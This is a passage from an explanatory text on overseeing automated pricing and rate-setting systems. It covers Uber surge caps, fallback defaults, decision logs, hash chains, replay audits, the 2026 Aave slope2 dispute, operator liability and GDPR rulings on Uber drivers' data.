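Ride-hailing companies face a similar problem when a model works as designed but its prices become unacceptable. Their software raises prices when passengers outnumber drivers, which also happens when people flee a disaster. New York law bans excessive prices for essential goods and services during an abnormal disruption of the market. In July 2014, Uber agreed with the state's attorney general on a formula for capping prices during such periods. The formula excludes the three highest prices charged on different days in the previous 60 days and uses the next highest as the cap.

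If the highest daily prices were 4.0, 3.5, 3.1 and 2.8 times the normal fare, the cap is 2.8. The software can still set any price below that. Because the formula uses past prices, nobody has to negotiate a number during the emergency. One or two extreme days cannot raise the cap, but four can, so passengers get less protection after frequent price surges.

A stricter alternative is to suspend surge prices. Uber did this by accident on New Year's Eve 2014, when its surge system in New York failed for 26 minutes. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* (Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, 2015) reports that fewer than a quarter of ride requests during the failure ended in a ride. Two of the three researchers worked for Uber, and the failure happened on a holiday rather than during a disaster, but the result shows that many passengers can go without a ride at normal fares when cars are scarce. A cap still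 lets prices rise enough to attract some additional drivers.

Someone also has to notice the emergency. After a gunman shot passengers on the Brooklyn subway in April 2022, Uber said it had turned off surge prices near the attack and capped them across the city. Some riders had already seen high fares, and the company promised to refund unintended charges. Refunds are a useful second fallback here because a company can return part of a fare much more easily than a lending protocol can reverse a forced sale.

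### Keeping a fallback usable

A default that was sensible when approved can become dangerous as conditions change, so it needs an expiry date. If a suitable interest rate typically moves by half a point a month and the operator can tolerate an error of one point, someone should review the default every two months. When the date passes, the system should alert staff and keep the old default until they replace it, since an old default is usually better than none. Emergency values need expiry dates too. With a two-week limit on Aave's emergency rates, someone would have had to decide whether Mantle's borrowers should keep paying 3%.

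Operators can test a switchover by turning off the model in one small market on a quiet day. The test shows how long the first manual change takes, whether the keys work, and what happens if one of two signers is on holiday. Operators can also calculate the fallback value every day while the model is running. A growing gap between the fallback value and the model's value is an early sign that one of them is wrong.

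People also need enough time to take over. Chaos Labs said its oracles made hundreds of changes a month across more than 250 markets. If a person needs an hour to analyse each change, 300 changes a month would occupy about two full-time employees. LlamaRisk's 13 proposals in August were far fewer, though one proposal can contain several changes. An operator can decide beforehand which parameters people will update first and which can safely stay unchanged.

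Chaos Labs also argued that a handover cannot pass on three years of operating experience. It had an interest in saying so, but people do lose skills they never use. An operator can maintain those skills by having staff set a few parameters themselves for one week each quarter, without seeing the model's proposals, and comparing the two sets of values.

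## Logs and audits: checking whether the model followed its approved rule

Whether outsiders can check that a model followed its approved rule depends mostly on what the operator recorded at the time. In February 2026, LlamaRisk alleged that Chaos Labs' software for setting interest rates on Aave had departed from its published rule during a shortage of ether, and Aave's token holders needed to rerun the software to check. After Chaos Labs left Aave that April and took its model with it, token holders could still look up every rate the software had set, but they could not rerun it to find out why.

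### What a decision log has to hold

A useful log entry lets someone who was not there work out how a value came about. The entry below is for the boots in the earlier example, whose proposed discount of 45% broke a step limit of 10 percentage points. (The details are invented.)

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,213; 5 October 2026, 04:00 UTC |
| Parameter | Discount on the boots in Germany |
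| Inputs | Sales and stock up to 4 October (fingerprint 9c41…); October revenue target (fingerprint 07be…) |
| Model and settings | Forecaster 4.2, optimiser 2.8, settings file 31 |
| Value in force before | 20% off (€160), since 28 September |
| Proposal | 45% off (€110) |
| Limits in force | Range 0% to 70%; step 10 points; minimum interval 7 days |
| Checks | Range passed; interval passed; step failed (25 points) |
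| Outcome | Rejected automatically, reason sent to the optimiser |
| Person and reason | None |
| Value in force after | 20% off (€160) |
| Fingerprint of entry 48,212 | e85a… |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one digit in the file changes the code, so the shop can store the large sales file once and use the code to identify it in thousands of log entries.

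If a category manager then sets a 35% discount, the log needs a second entry with the manager's name, the reason for the override, who approved it, and the number of the rejected proposal.

Each log entry should include the limits in force at the time, because they change. Aave raised the step limit for slope2 from 5 points to 20 in March 2025, so an auditor who knew only the new limit would wrongly approve a 12-point change made the year before. The log also needs an entry when the model runs and proposes nothing, so that an auditor doesn't mistake a week without proposals for a crash.

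When a language model acts through tools, its logs need one more field, identifying the person on whose authority it acts. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that this authority should be checked and recorded at the tool call, when the model's text turns into an action. By then the request may have passed from a user through one agent to another, each with its own credentials. After reviewing 89 sources, they conclude that few documented systems can reliably trace an agent's action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it later.

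Storage limits rarely justify leaving details out of a log. A retailer that sets a million prices a week and records two kilobytes for each one produces about 100 gigabytes of logs a year, which fits on a cheap disk. The next section covers legal duties to keep these records.

### Hash chains

An operator under suspicion could edit its log. The last row of the example makes this harder, because each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before:

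fingerprint of entry n = hash(contents of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Suppose someone later changes the rejected proposal in entry 48,213 from 45% to 28% to make the model's record look better. The entry's fingerprint then no longer matches the copy in entry 48,214. Updating that copy to match changes the fingerprint of 48,214, which then no longer matches the copy in 48,215, and so on to the end of the log.

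The operator can still recalculate the whole chain, since it owns the computer. It therefore has to give the latest fingerprint to someone else at regular intervals, for example by sending it to an auditor or publishing it on a blockchain. If it does this every midnight, it can rewrite at most the current day's entries without being caught.

A hash chain doesn't stop an operator from recording a false reason in the first place or leaving a decision out. An auditor can catch omissions by comparing the log with the prices customers paid, because every price change should have an entry.

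### What a replay proves

In a replay, an auditor runs the recorded model on the recorded inputs and compares the result with the recorded proposal. Suppose that proposal was 45%. If the replay also gives 45%, the model could have produced the proposal without anyone typing it in. If the replay gives 30%, something in the log entry is wrong.

A replay can succeed even if the sales figures were false or the recorded model isn't the version the company approved. The auditor can check the version by comparing fingerprints. A replay can also succeed when the rule itself is bad. The faulty Aave update of March 2026 would probably have replayed perfectly, because the software did what its engineers had designed it to do.

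An auditor can replay a random sample of decisions instead of all of them. If 5% of an operator's decisions departed from the rule, an auditor who replayed 60 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of catching at least one departure. This works only if the operator can't guess which decisions the auditor will choose.

Replay also requires that nothing unrecorded influences the program. If a program reads its computer's clock, a later run will read a different time and may produce a different result. LlamaRisk's *Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE* describes how its new controller for bond-like tokens avoids this. The controller reads only blockchain data that can no longer change, and takes the time and any random numbers from Chainlink's CRE, the system it runs on, instead of from a local machine.

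Language models are harder to replay. They usually choose each word at random from a list of likely ones. An operator can switch off this randomness, but the output may still vary because computers round numbers, which makes the order of additions matter. In arithmetic that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A busy server groups requests, and the group's size can change the order of the additions. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit.

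The operator should store the exact text the model received and the tool call it made in response. An auditor can then rerun the ordinary code that extracted the price and checked the limits. The model's output can vary between runs, so the auditor can only test it statistically. If the log records that the model offered a tungsten cube at $54, but 100 new runs on the same text never produce that price, the chance of the model offering it is probably below 3%. That is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the log entry is false.

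### What different audits can find

| Audit | What it examines | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Prices, losses, complaints | Harm, even from a rule that everyone followed | The cause of the harm, or a broken rule that did no damage |
| Behaviour against the specification | Values, inputs and the published rule | Departures from the rule | A bad rule, or conduct on which the rule is vague |
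| Code and data | Programs, settings, training data | Faults that have not yet caused a bad value | Whether the operator runs the version it showed the auditor |

Code audits are good at finding faults before anyone triggers them. ChainSecurity, for example, found that Sky's operators could exceed a step limit by listing a rate twice. Trail of Bits' *Chainlink LlamaRisk LlamaGuard NAV CRE* (2026) reports on one week's work auditing another LlamaRisk system, which values tokens backed by assets outside the blockchain. The security firm found three minor problems. One was that the code did not log when someone replaced the oracle's address, so an auditor reading the public log later could have missed that the numbers came from a different source.

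Rent cases also rely on code inspection, which RealPage's court-approved monitor may carry out. But reading code takes skilled people and the operator's cooperation. A behavioural audit needs neither if the rule, inputs and values are all public. LlamaRisk attempted one in February 2026 with only some of this information.

### The published rule for slope2

Slope2 is the steep part of Aave's interest curve, which applies once utilization passes the kink. Chaos Labs' *Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles* argued that a fixed, steep slope could make a shortage worse. Many people borrow ether to multiply a small gain, often with 5 to 10 times their own money, and earn margins of only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. A sudden jump in the rate makes them all close their positions at once, while new deposits take longer to arrive.

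Chaos Labs therefore proposed a slope that starts low and grows while the shortage lasts. LlamaRisk gives the formula as

new slope2 = old slope2 × e^(k × φ × t)

where t is the time since the last calculation and k sets the speed of growth. φ measures how far utilization has passed the kink, from 0 at the kink to 1 when the pool is empty. Once utilization is back below the kink, slope2 shrinks at a steady rate towards a floor.

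Under the proposal, the rule had to make borrowing more expensive the further utilization rose above the kink and the longer it stayed there. It also had to keep the borrowing rate between a lower and an upper bound, "enforced mechanically, not heuristically". Chaos Labs was to choose the settings through a documented process that others could reproduce. According to a line LlamaRisk quotes, slope2 itself is also always kept within predefined limits.

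For ether on Aave's main market, Chaos Labs cut slope2 from 20% to 8% before the launch. It had announced that slope2 would start at its minimum value in each market. But *Technical maintenance proposals*, which describes what the contract would enforce, lists no minimum for slope2. The contract let the software change only slope2, and only for approved assets, by at most 4 points at a time with at least 8 hours between changes.

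### February 2026, hour by hour

The times below are from LlamaRisk's report, which combined the recorded settings with hourly borrowing rates.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Slope2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February, 07:00 | Utilization passes the 92% kink | 8% |
| 6 February, 13:00 | Oracle cuts slope2 with utilization at 95.42% | 6.5% |
| 7 February, 03:00 | First increase | 8.36% |
| 7 February, 11:00 | Second increase | 9.75% |
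| 7 February, 15:00 | Chaos Labs moves the kink to 94% | 9.75% |
| 12 February, 05:00 | Slope2 falls below 8% again | Below 8% |
| 13 February, 11:00 | Last of several cuts | 6.73% |
| 14 February, 15:00 | Utilization passes the new kink | 6.73% |
| 15 February, 02:00 | Utilization peaks at 99.85% | 6.73% |
| 16 February, 10:00 | First increase since the new shortage began | 9.15% |

Anyone can check how the first cut, which lowered slope2 from 8% to 6.5%, affected the borrowing rate. Slope1 was 2.35%, and utilization was 3.42 percentage points above the kink, which was 8 points below full utilization. With slope2 at 8%, the borrowing rate would have been 2.35 + 8 × 3.42/8 = 5.77%. At 6.5%, it was 5.13%, the rate LlamaRisk observed.

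The highest possible rate is the sum of both slopes, since this pool has no base rate. Slope1 was 2.45% by the time of the second shortage, so the maximum was 2.45% + 6.73% = 9.18%. It would have been 10.45% with a slope2 of 8%, and 22.45% with the former slope2 of 20%. LlamaRisk gives all three maximums correctly.

However, one of its best-known figures appears to be wrong. LlamaRisk says that slope2 spent 125 consecutive hours below 8%, from 05:00 on 12 February to 10:00 on 16 February, but those times are only 101 hours apart. A 125-hour period ending then would have started at 05:00 on 11 February, when slope2 was still at 9.75% according to the same report. The argument still holds, because four days is a long time to spend below a supposed floor.

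The change to the kink reduced the rate more than any of the oracle's cuts. At 93.82% utilization, borrowers would have paid 2.35 + 9.75 × 1.82/8 = 4.57% with the old kink and slope1, but they paid 2.45% with the new ones. Chaos Labs' *Adjust WETH Interest Rate Curve on Aave V3* (2026) announced this ordinary manual change as temporary relief for borrowers, and gave the reasons and both the old and the new values. No one outside the company had that much information about the oracle's cut a day earlier.

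### Chaos Labs' reply

In its reply under LlamaRisk's report, Chaos Labs denied that its oracle had departed from the specification. It called 8% a starting point that it could adjust, not a floor that the protocol enforced. It said it had deliberately lowered slope2 to 6.5% because staking yields were falling. It argued that the specification fixed the general shape of the response and left the settings to the risk manager.

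The reply is right that the contract had no floor, but the published documents support it less well. Chaos Labs had described the starting values as minimums, and it had promised mechanical bounds because a floor would stop risky borrowing from becoming cheap again after a shortage. Governance had approved a rule with a floor that the contract did not enforce, and outsiders could not see whether Chaos Labs' own software enforced it.

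The cut to 6.5% is also hard to reconcile with the formula. When utilization is above the kink, φ is positive, so slope2 can only rise for any positive k. An outsider can therefore tell, without knowing Chaos Labs' settings, that the growth formula did not produce the cut. Chaos Labs did not claim otherwise. It described the cut as a decision, which makes it closer to an override than to an output of the rule.

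LlamaRisk and Chaos Labs disagreed about whether the departure did any harm. LlamaRisk argued that the shortages seemed to last longer than they would have under the old curve. Chaos Labs answered that depositors had withdrawn more than 600,000 ether from 2 February on, while debts had shrunk by only about 340,000, without a disorderly rush or unpaid loans. This evidence about outcomes can't show that the software followed its rule.

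LlamaRisk's own earlier research partly supports Chaos Labs on outcomes. LlamaRisk's comment on *Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles* (2025) examined repayments between June and August 2025. Borrowers of ether repaid an extra 4,013 ether an hour once the rate passed 4%, but repayments showed no statistically significant jump at 6.5%. In February 2026 the rate was already above 4% when Chaos Labs made the first cut, and it reached 9% in the second shortage. The borrowers most sensitive to rates may have left by then, so a maximum of 22% might not have increased repayments much, though it might still have attracted deposits.

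### Whether the step limit caused the delay

The limit of 4 points every 8 hours doesn't explain what happened, although LlamaRisk suspected that it had constrained the oracle. LlamaRisk had the same concern before the launch, when its *Slope2 Parameter Adjustments for Risk Oracle Deployment* proposed a limit of 6 to 8 points.

In the first shortage, slope2 had not changed for days, so the oracle could have raised it to 12% as soon as utilization passed the kink. With another increase every 8 hours, slope2 could have reached 24% by 07:00 the next morning, but it was only 8.36%. In the second shortage, the limits allowed six increases before 10:00 on 16 February, enough to take slope2 from 6.73% to 30.73%. The oracle made only one, which raised it to 9.15%. None of the increases LlamaRisk lists came close to the 4-point limit. The minimum interval may have delayed the increase at 11:00 on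 7 February, which came exactly 8 hours after the previous one.

Chaos Labs said its software skipped very small changes. That may explain the 97 hours without an update after the first shortage, when utilization stayed near the new kink, but it explains the second shortage poorly. The oracle published a change of 0.52 points on 17 February, so the smallest change it would submit was probably no larger than that.

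The first shortage shows roughly how fast the formula should have reacted. Slope2 rose from 6.5% to 8.36% in 14 hours, while borrowing rates of 4.5% to 6.5% put φ between about 0.33 and 0.64. If the oracle was following its formula in those hours, k was between 2.8% and 5.4% an hour. Even with the lower k, slope2 would have risen by more than 0.52 points within about three hours of the large withdrawal on the night of 14 February, but the oracle did not update it for another day and a half.

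That leaves the explanation Chaos Labs emphasised, a deliberate slowing of the growth rate. *Adjustment of Slope 2 on Aave V3 Plasma* (Chaos Labs, 2026) makes this choice look less consistent. The oracle did not yet cover the ether pool on the Plasma blockchain, where utilization had been between 99% and 100% for more than 24 hours. On 16 February, Chaos Labs said that pool's maximum rate of about 10.5% was too low to make borrowers repay in time or to attract deposits. It proposed raising slope2 from 8% to 14% to imitate the oracle. In the main pool, where the oracle was running, the maximum had been even lower, at 9.18%, until that morning. The shortage on Plasma had been more persistent, which may justify some of the difference.

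LlamaRisk overstated one point too. Its wording suggests that if slope2 had grown properly from 15:00 on 14 February, the maximum rate would have been substantially higher than even the old curve allowed. But if the pool had been completely empty from 15:00 and slope2 had grown by 5.4% an hour, the fastest growth consistent with the first shortage, it would have risen from 8% to only 14.5% by 02:00. The approved rule was slow by design, and the token holders who voted for it had accepted a weaker first response than the old 20%.

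### Why public transactions did not settle the dispute

The blockchain recorded every value of slope2, the time of each change and the state of the pool. It did not record k, the rate of decay, the floor in the software's settings or the smallest change the software would submit. It also did not record the values that the software calculated but never sent, or the data on staking queues that Chaos Labs cited. LlamaRisk therefore could not tell whether the floor had been set below 8%, whether the enforcement code was broken, or both. The public record would also have been the same if a person had entered 6.5% by hand.

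A single entry in a decision log, for 13:00 on 6 February, would have shown the settings, when they last changed, who changed them and why. It would not have shown whether 8% was supposed to be a floor, because that depends on what the specification meant. A specification has to list its settings and who may change them so that an auditor has something definite to compare the model's behaviour with.

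Chaos Labs promised to announce future changes to its settings and algorithm. Another forum member replied that this did not replace an account of what had happened, and asked for a timeline, the exact settings and a cause for each departure. The discussion ends with that request. LlamaRisk had foreseen part of the problem when Aave first automated an interest curve. It supported the plan but warned, in its comment on *Interest Rate Curve Risk Oracle*, that the automation would make Aave more dependent on Chaos Labs' infrastructure and models.

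The 8% floor did not last. LlamaRisk's *IRM Changes on Aave V3* (2026) lists slope2 for the main ether pool as 6% just before the run on 18 April. In May, LlamaRisk restored the 6% value as part of a return to the earlier settings, although in February it had objected to a higher value of 6.5%.

### A public registry and a second signature

LlamaRisk's simplest remedy was a public registry of the oracle's settings, updated whenever one changed. Anyone could then have checked on 6 February whether the floor was 8% or 6.5%. The operator could still change the floor, but the change would be public.

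Publishing the settings, including k, makes it easier for a large depositor to calculate the profit from manipulating a pool's interest rate. Chaos Labs' proposal describes how such a depositor can withdraw part of its money to push the pool past the kink, then collect the higher interest on the rest. But secrecy offers weak protection, since a depositor can estimate k from past changes, as shown above. Honest borrowers have less time for such calculations, so they benefit more from publication.

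Requiring a second signature would do more than a registry because it can stop a change. Before Chaos Labs left, manual changes at Aave needed signatures from both Chaos Labs and BGD Labs, but the oracle's automatic updates needed neither. Signing every automatic update would remove most of the benefit of automation, but signing only changes to the settings would be much less work and would have covered the decision to go below 8%.

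Requiring a second signature adds little protection if the second signer can't check the number. Aave Labs, the current co-signer, reviews the technical side and security of LlamaRisk's recommendations. Before April, Aave had two risk managers, and LlamaRisk described its job as making sure that no single team's judgement went unchecked. LlamaRisk has since taken over the other team's work. Some checking between firms remains, because TokenLogic also proposes changes to interest rates, and LlamaRisk reviewed one set in August.

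### LlamaRisk's replacement system

In May 2026, Aave's token holders backed a contract extension for LlamaRisk (2026) in a preliminary vote, with almost no opposition. Under the extension, Aave would get automated software that it owned and that LlamaRisk could not shut down without the token holders' consent. The software's first part is a controller for bond-like tokens, which sets their liquidation settings and the discount rate Aave uses to value them as collateral.

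An update passes through four stages. A program on Chainlink's system reads the market data and the public registry of settings, calculates a value and signs a report. A contract called the router checks that the report comes from the registered version of the program and publishes the value. Aave's existing contracts then check the timing and range of the change, and a further contract applies it. Once the report arrives, the remaining steps normally happen in one transaction. If the later checks fail, the published value stays on record without taking effect, so outsiders can also see refused proposals.

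Since the formulas, settings and inputs are public, anyone can replay an update. Suppose the recorded discount is 7% in the earlier example, where the smoothed market rate is 8%, maturity is six months away and the target is 7.84%. If the recorded price may fall by at most 0.1% of face value per update, the discount may rise by at most 0.001/0.5, or 0.2 percentage points. The new discount should therefore be 7.2%, and any other number would need an explanation.

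A published rule can also be tested before anyone approves it. LlamaRisk tested the rule on historical data from 16 markets, using different thresholds for making a change. At a 0.2% threshold, Aave would have valued the tokens above the market price a third of the time, typically by about 0.06%.

Each version of the program has its own identifier, and several people must sign before the router accepts a new version, so an operator can't quietly replace the code. But someone has to read the code to learn what a given version does. LlamaRisk said in April that Aave Labs and trusted partners could see it, which gives fewer people access than publishing it would. LlamaRisk also planned for the security firm Certora to review the program together with the contracts.

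At the end of August, the controller was still waiting for a vote to activate it. LlamaRisk's original design let the company update the settings in the registry. In its August update, LlamaRisk said that none of its single-key accounts holds any role in the system, which does not rule out a role for an account with several signers. Slope2 is due to move to the same system later. For now, people set it by hand and explain their choices publicly, but they have no formula that an outsider could replay.

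### Cryptographic proofs

An operator that wants to keep its model secret can't let the public replay its calculations, but a cryptographic proof could give outsiders similar assurance. The operator first publishes a fingerprint of the approved model and its settings. With each new value, it sends a short proof that the model with this fingerprint, run on the stated inputs, produces that value. A contract can check the proof without repeating the calculation or having access to the model.

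If Aave had required such proofs, its contract would have rejected a slope2 of 6.5% unless the approved settings allowed it. But a proof doesn't show that the inputs are true or the settings sensible. An operator that can replace the fingerprint at any time can also prove any result it wants. People also need a separate way to change values in an emergency, because someone who corrects a faulty value by hand can't supply a proof.

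For a simple formula, the cost is modest. Checking a compact proof on Ethereum takes very roughly 250,000 units of gas, the measure by which the network charges for computation. *WETH Interest Rate Adjustment* (TokenLogic, 2026) valued 1.74 million ether at about $4.1 billion in August, or about $2,360 each. At that price, a check costs about $0.60 when gas is cheap, at a billionth of an ether per unit, and about $12 when gas is 20 times as expensive. Three updates a day, the most that slope2's minimum interval allows, would cost about $13,000 a year per pool at the higher gas price. By comparison, LlamaRisk's new contract pays it three million of Aave's dollar tokens a year, plus 5,000 AAVE. Producing the proof takes very little computing time for a formula with a handful of multiplications.

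Proving a language model's run takes far more computing, because the model performs billions of multiplications for every word. *zkLLM*, a 2024 paper by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, reported proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. Methods have probably improved since then. At that speed, proving 300 decisions a month would take about 75 hours of computing, which an operator might accept for important interest rates. A retailer using such a model to set a million prices a week would need about 1,500 machines running day and night to prove them all. It could instead let an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement replay 60 randomly chosen prices.

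## Who answers for the number: operators, overseers and the law

A complete log can establish who did what, but deciding who should pay for a harmful number is harder because at least five parties may have contributed to it. The table lists these parties for the Aave liquidations of March 2026, when a faulty update undervalued the collateral of 34 accounts.

| Party | What it controls | At Aave |
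|---|---|---|
| Builder | How the software computes a value | Chaos Labs (the oracle) and BGD Labs (the price cap's contract) |
| Operator | When the software runs and what it submits | Chaos Labs |
| Approver of the limits | What the software may change | Aave's token holders |
| Overseer | Whether a bad value stays in force | Chaos Labs and BGD Labs, as joint signers |
| Beneficiary | Often nothing | Liquidators, and Aave itself through a fee |

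Chaos Labs filled three of these roles, which made it easier than usual to say who was responsible. In the rental market, RealPage builds the software, a landlord operates it, and a building manager may click "accept", so each can blame another.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. At Aave that was probably Chaos Labs, whose software only had to compare the new cap with the live exchange ratio before submitting it. BGD Labs could have built the same comparison into the contract. The token holders had voted for the automation, but few could have noticed that two linked numbers would move at different speeds. Liquidators could not have prevented the harm, because if one had held back, another would have taken the collateral.

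### Who was to pay for the liquidations

Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the operator, wherever the root cause lay, but the refund plan did not ask it for money. One day after the incident, TokenLogic proposed that Aave's treasury refund every affected borrower, since the borrowers had done nothing wrong. The sums in ether were roughly these:

| Source of the refund | ETH |
|---|---|
| A company that assembles Ethereum's blocks, which returned part of the gains | 142 |
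| One of the traders, after negotiations with BGD Labs | 42 |
| The fee Aave had earned on the liquidations | 13 |
| Aave's treasury | 317 |
| Chaos Labs | 0 |

The treasury's share was close to what the traders and block builders had kept. BeInCrypto reports that Aave's founder said the protocol itself was unaffected, and notes that the treasury's money comes from protocol revenue. The token holders who control that money would therefore bear most of the remaining loss.

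One forum member supported the refund but objected to Aave's treasury paying for it. The member argued that if Aave pays for every mistake, its service providers have no financial reason to test their work properly. The member wanted the responsible company to promise repayment, in cash or through deductions from its fees. Another member asked why TokenLogic was taking the plan straight to a binding vote without the usual preliminary steps.

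At the price of ether that morning, 317 ETH was worth about $650,000. Chaos Labs put Aave's revenue for 2025 at $142 million and its own budget at $3 million. The loss was less than half a percent of Aave's 2025 revenue, but would have been more than a fifth of Chaos Labs's annual budget.

That difference affects the operator's incentive to test. Suppose, using invented figures, that a better test costs the operator $40,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $650,000 loss from 10% to 2%. The test saves 8% of $650,000, or $52,000 a year on average. An operator that has to repay losses will pay for the test. Otherwise, its only reasons to do so are to protect its reputation and its contract.

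When Chaos Labs left Aave in April, it complained that no settled law or safe harbour defined what a risk manager owes when a protocol fails, and described the role as having a small upside and an uncapped downside. Unlimited liability would add little to an operator's care, because a company with a budget of $3 million could not have repaid a loss of $30 million. Aave could instead hold back part of the fee or cap the operator's liability at, say, half a year's budget. In this case, that cap would have been $1.5 million, enough to cover the treasury's whole share.

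Token holders' legal position is also unsettled. In November 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit against Lido's DAO to continue on the theory that it was a general partnership, whose members can be liable for its debts. The ruling came early in the case and concerned the sale of tokens, but the same theory could in principle apply to people who vote on a risk oracle's limits.

### The moral crumple zone

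Companies often put a person between the software and the customer, and that person is easy to blame when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology, despite having had little control over it.

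One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. An indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and early accounts of the accident blamed them.

The same situation can arise in a pricing department. If software sends one manager 2,000 price changes in an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds to review each. If a bad price goes out, the decision log will show that she approved it, even though the people who set her workload had more control over the outcome.

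Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight and finds two faults in them. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's errors. The promise of oversight also makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, because the agency can point to the person in charge of checking it.

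Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, then give the public a chance to review the plan. He writes about public decisions such as bail and benefits, but a company can apply the same test to prices. Zalando did something similar when it blocked some managers' overrides at random and measured the effect on profit.

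### Time, information and authority

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures come from bad working conditions, and that a person with time, information and authority can oversee these systems well. Zalando's results partly support them, since the better-rated half of its managers' overrides raised profits. Hotel managers had the authority to set a different room rate but rarely took the time to do so.

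The Aave signers had the authority to correct the price and, after the update, the information they needed to do so. They corrected it a little over four hours later, but the liquidations were over in about two minutes. No overseer, however diligent, could have stopped the liquidations in that time, so it would be unfair to hold the signers responsible as overseers. Chaos Labs' responsibility depends on what it could have tested before the update.

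In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* distinguishes oversight of a specific process from general control over a whole system, where people decide whether to use the system but need not watch each process. For a parameter that changes every hour, general control may be the only realistic kind. It puts responsibility on the executive who decides to keep using the system rather than the clerk whose name is on the latest change.

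Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that European rules on human oversight neglect the quality of that oversight and the place of overseers in an organisation's governance.

### Drivers' rights under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The main exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give an opinion and contest the decision. Other articles give people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

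This law covers decisions about individuals, so it is hard to apply to a parameter such as a price. A shop that charges everyone €140 for the same boots has made no decision about any particular customer. The law becomes relevant when the number depends on personal data, such as a driver's record of accepting rides.

Drivers from the UK and Portugal brought the leading cases in Amsterdam, against Uber and its rival Ola. In 2021 a court found that Ola had subjected drivers to automated decisions. The drivers' lawyer said he knew of no earlier finding of this kind about workers (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

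The appeal court went further on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that the drivers had asked about Uber's systems for matching them with passengers and setting fares in advance. They had also asked about Ola's "earning profile" and fraud score. According to a press report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the court counted assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring them for fraud and deactivating their accounts as automated decisions. Uber therefore had to explain how it used drivers' personal data and profiles in its dynamic pay and pricing. In the dismissal case, the court also found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic, so the decision still fell under Article 22.

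Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). That order concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed and did not assess whether their pay had been fair.

In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on software that only advises. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates scores, and banks decide whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company that sells recommendations therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else.

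### What 258 drivers' records revealed

The right to personal data has also let outsiders audit Uber without its cooperation. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used data that 258 UK drivers had obtained from the company through access requests, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024.

Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, at first 20% and later 25%. Under the dynamic pricing it introduced from February 2023, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. Uber also stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid. The records still contained the fares but no trip identifiers, so the researchers matched payments to trips by their times.

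| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, counting time spent waiting for jobs | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, not counting it | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of a fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share | 25% | 29% |
| Fare income left to Uber per hour worked, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The first two rows compare pay in the years before and after the change, adjusted for inflation and before deducting drivers' costs. Pay fell by 14% when waiting time is included, but by only 3% when it is left out. Most of the decline therefore came from longer waits, for which Uber does not pay. A UK employment tribunal had counted waiting as work, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2021.

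Uber's average share stayed the same because it took more of some fares and less of others, and sometimes paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. In a hypothetical pair of trips costing £10 and £40, a flat 25% share gives Uber £12.50. If Uber instead takes 10% of the smaller fare and 40% of the larger one, the average of its two percentages is still 25%, but it receives £17. Binns and colleagues found that Uber's share did rise with the fare. An average take rate, which Uber began showing drivers each week around the end of 2024, would not reveal this pattern.

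The increase from £8.47 to £11.70 should be interpreted with some caution. UK retail prices rose by more than a quarter between the midpoints of the two periods, so if these amounts are not adjusted for inflation, rising prices explain much of the difference. The records also lack Uber's share for the year just before dynamic pricing, because the company changed how it stored the data.

Of 114 drivers with records throughout the two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Those who earned more tended to have accepted a slightly larger share of the jobs offered to them.

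The weakest finding is that pay became unpredictable. The researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and tested it on another year's. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the model did worse than guessing the average. Models trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. But models trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023 trips and 0.83 on 2024 trips, which is hard to explain if dynamic pricing had made earlier experience useless. The change in Uber's records in 2022 might have made the models less accurate.

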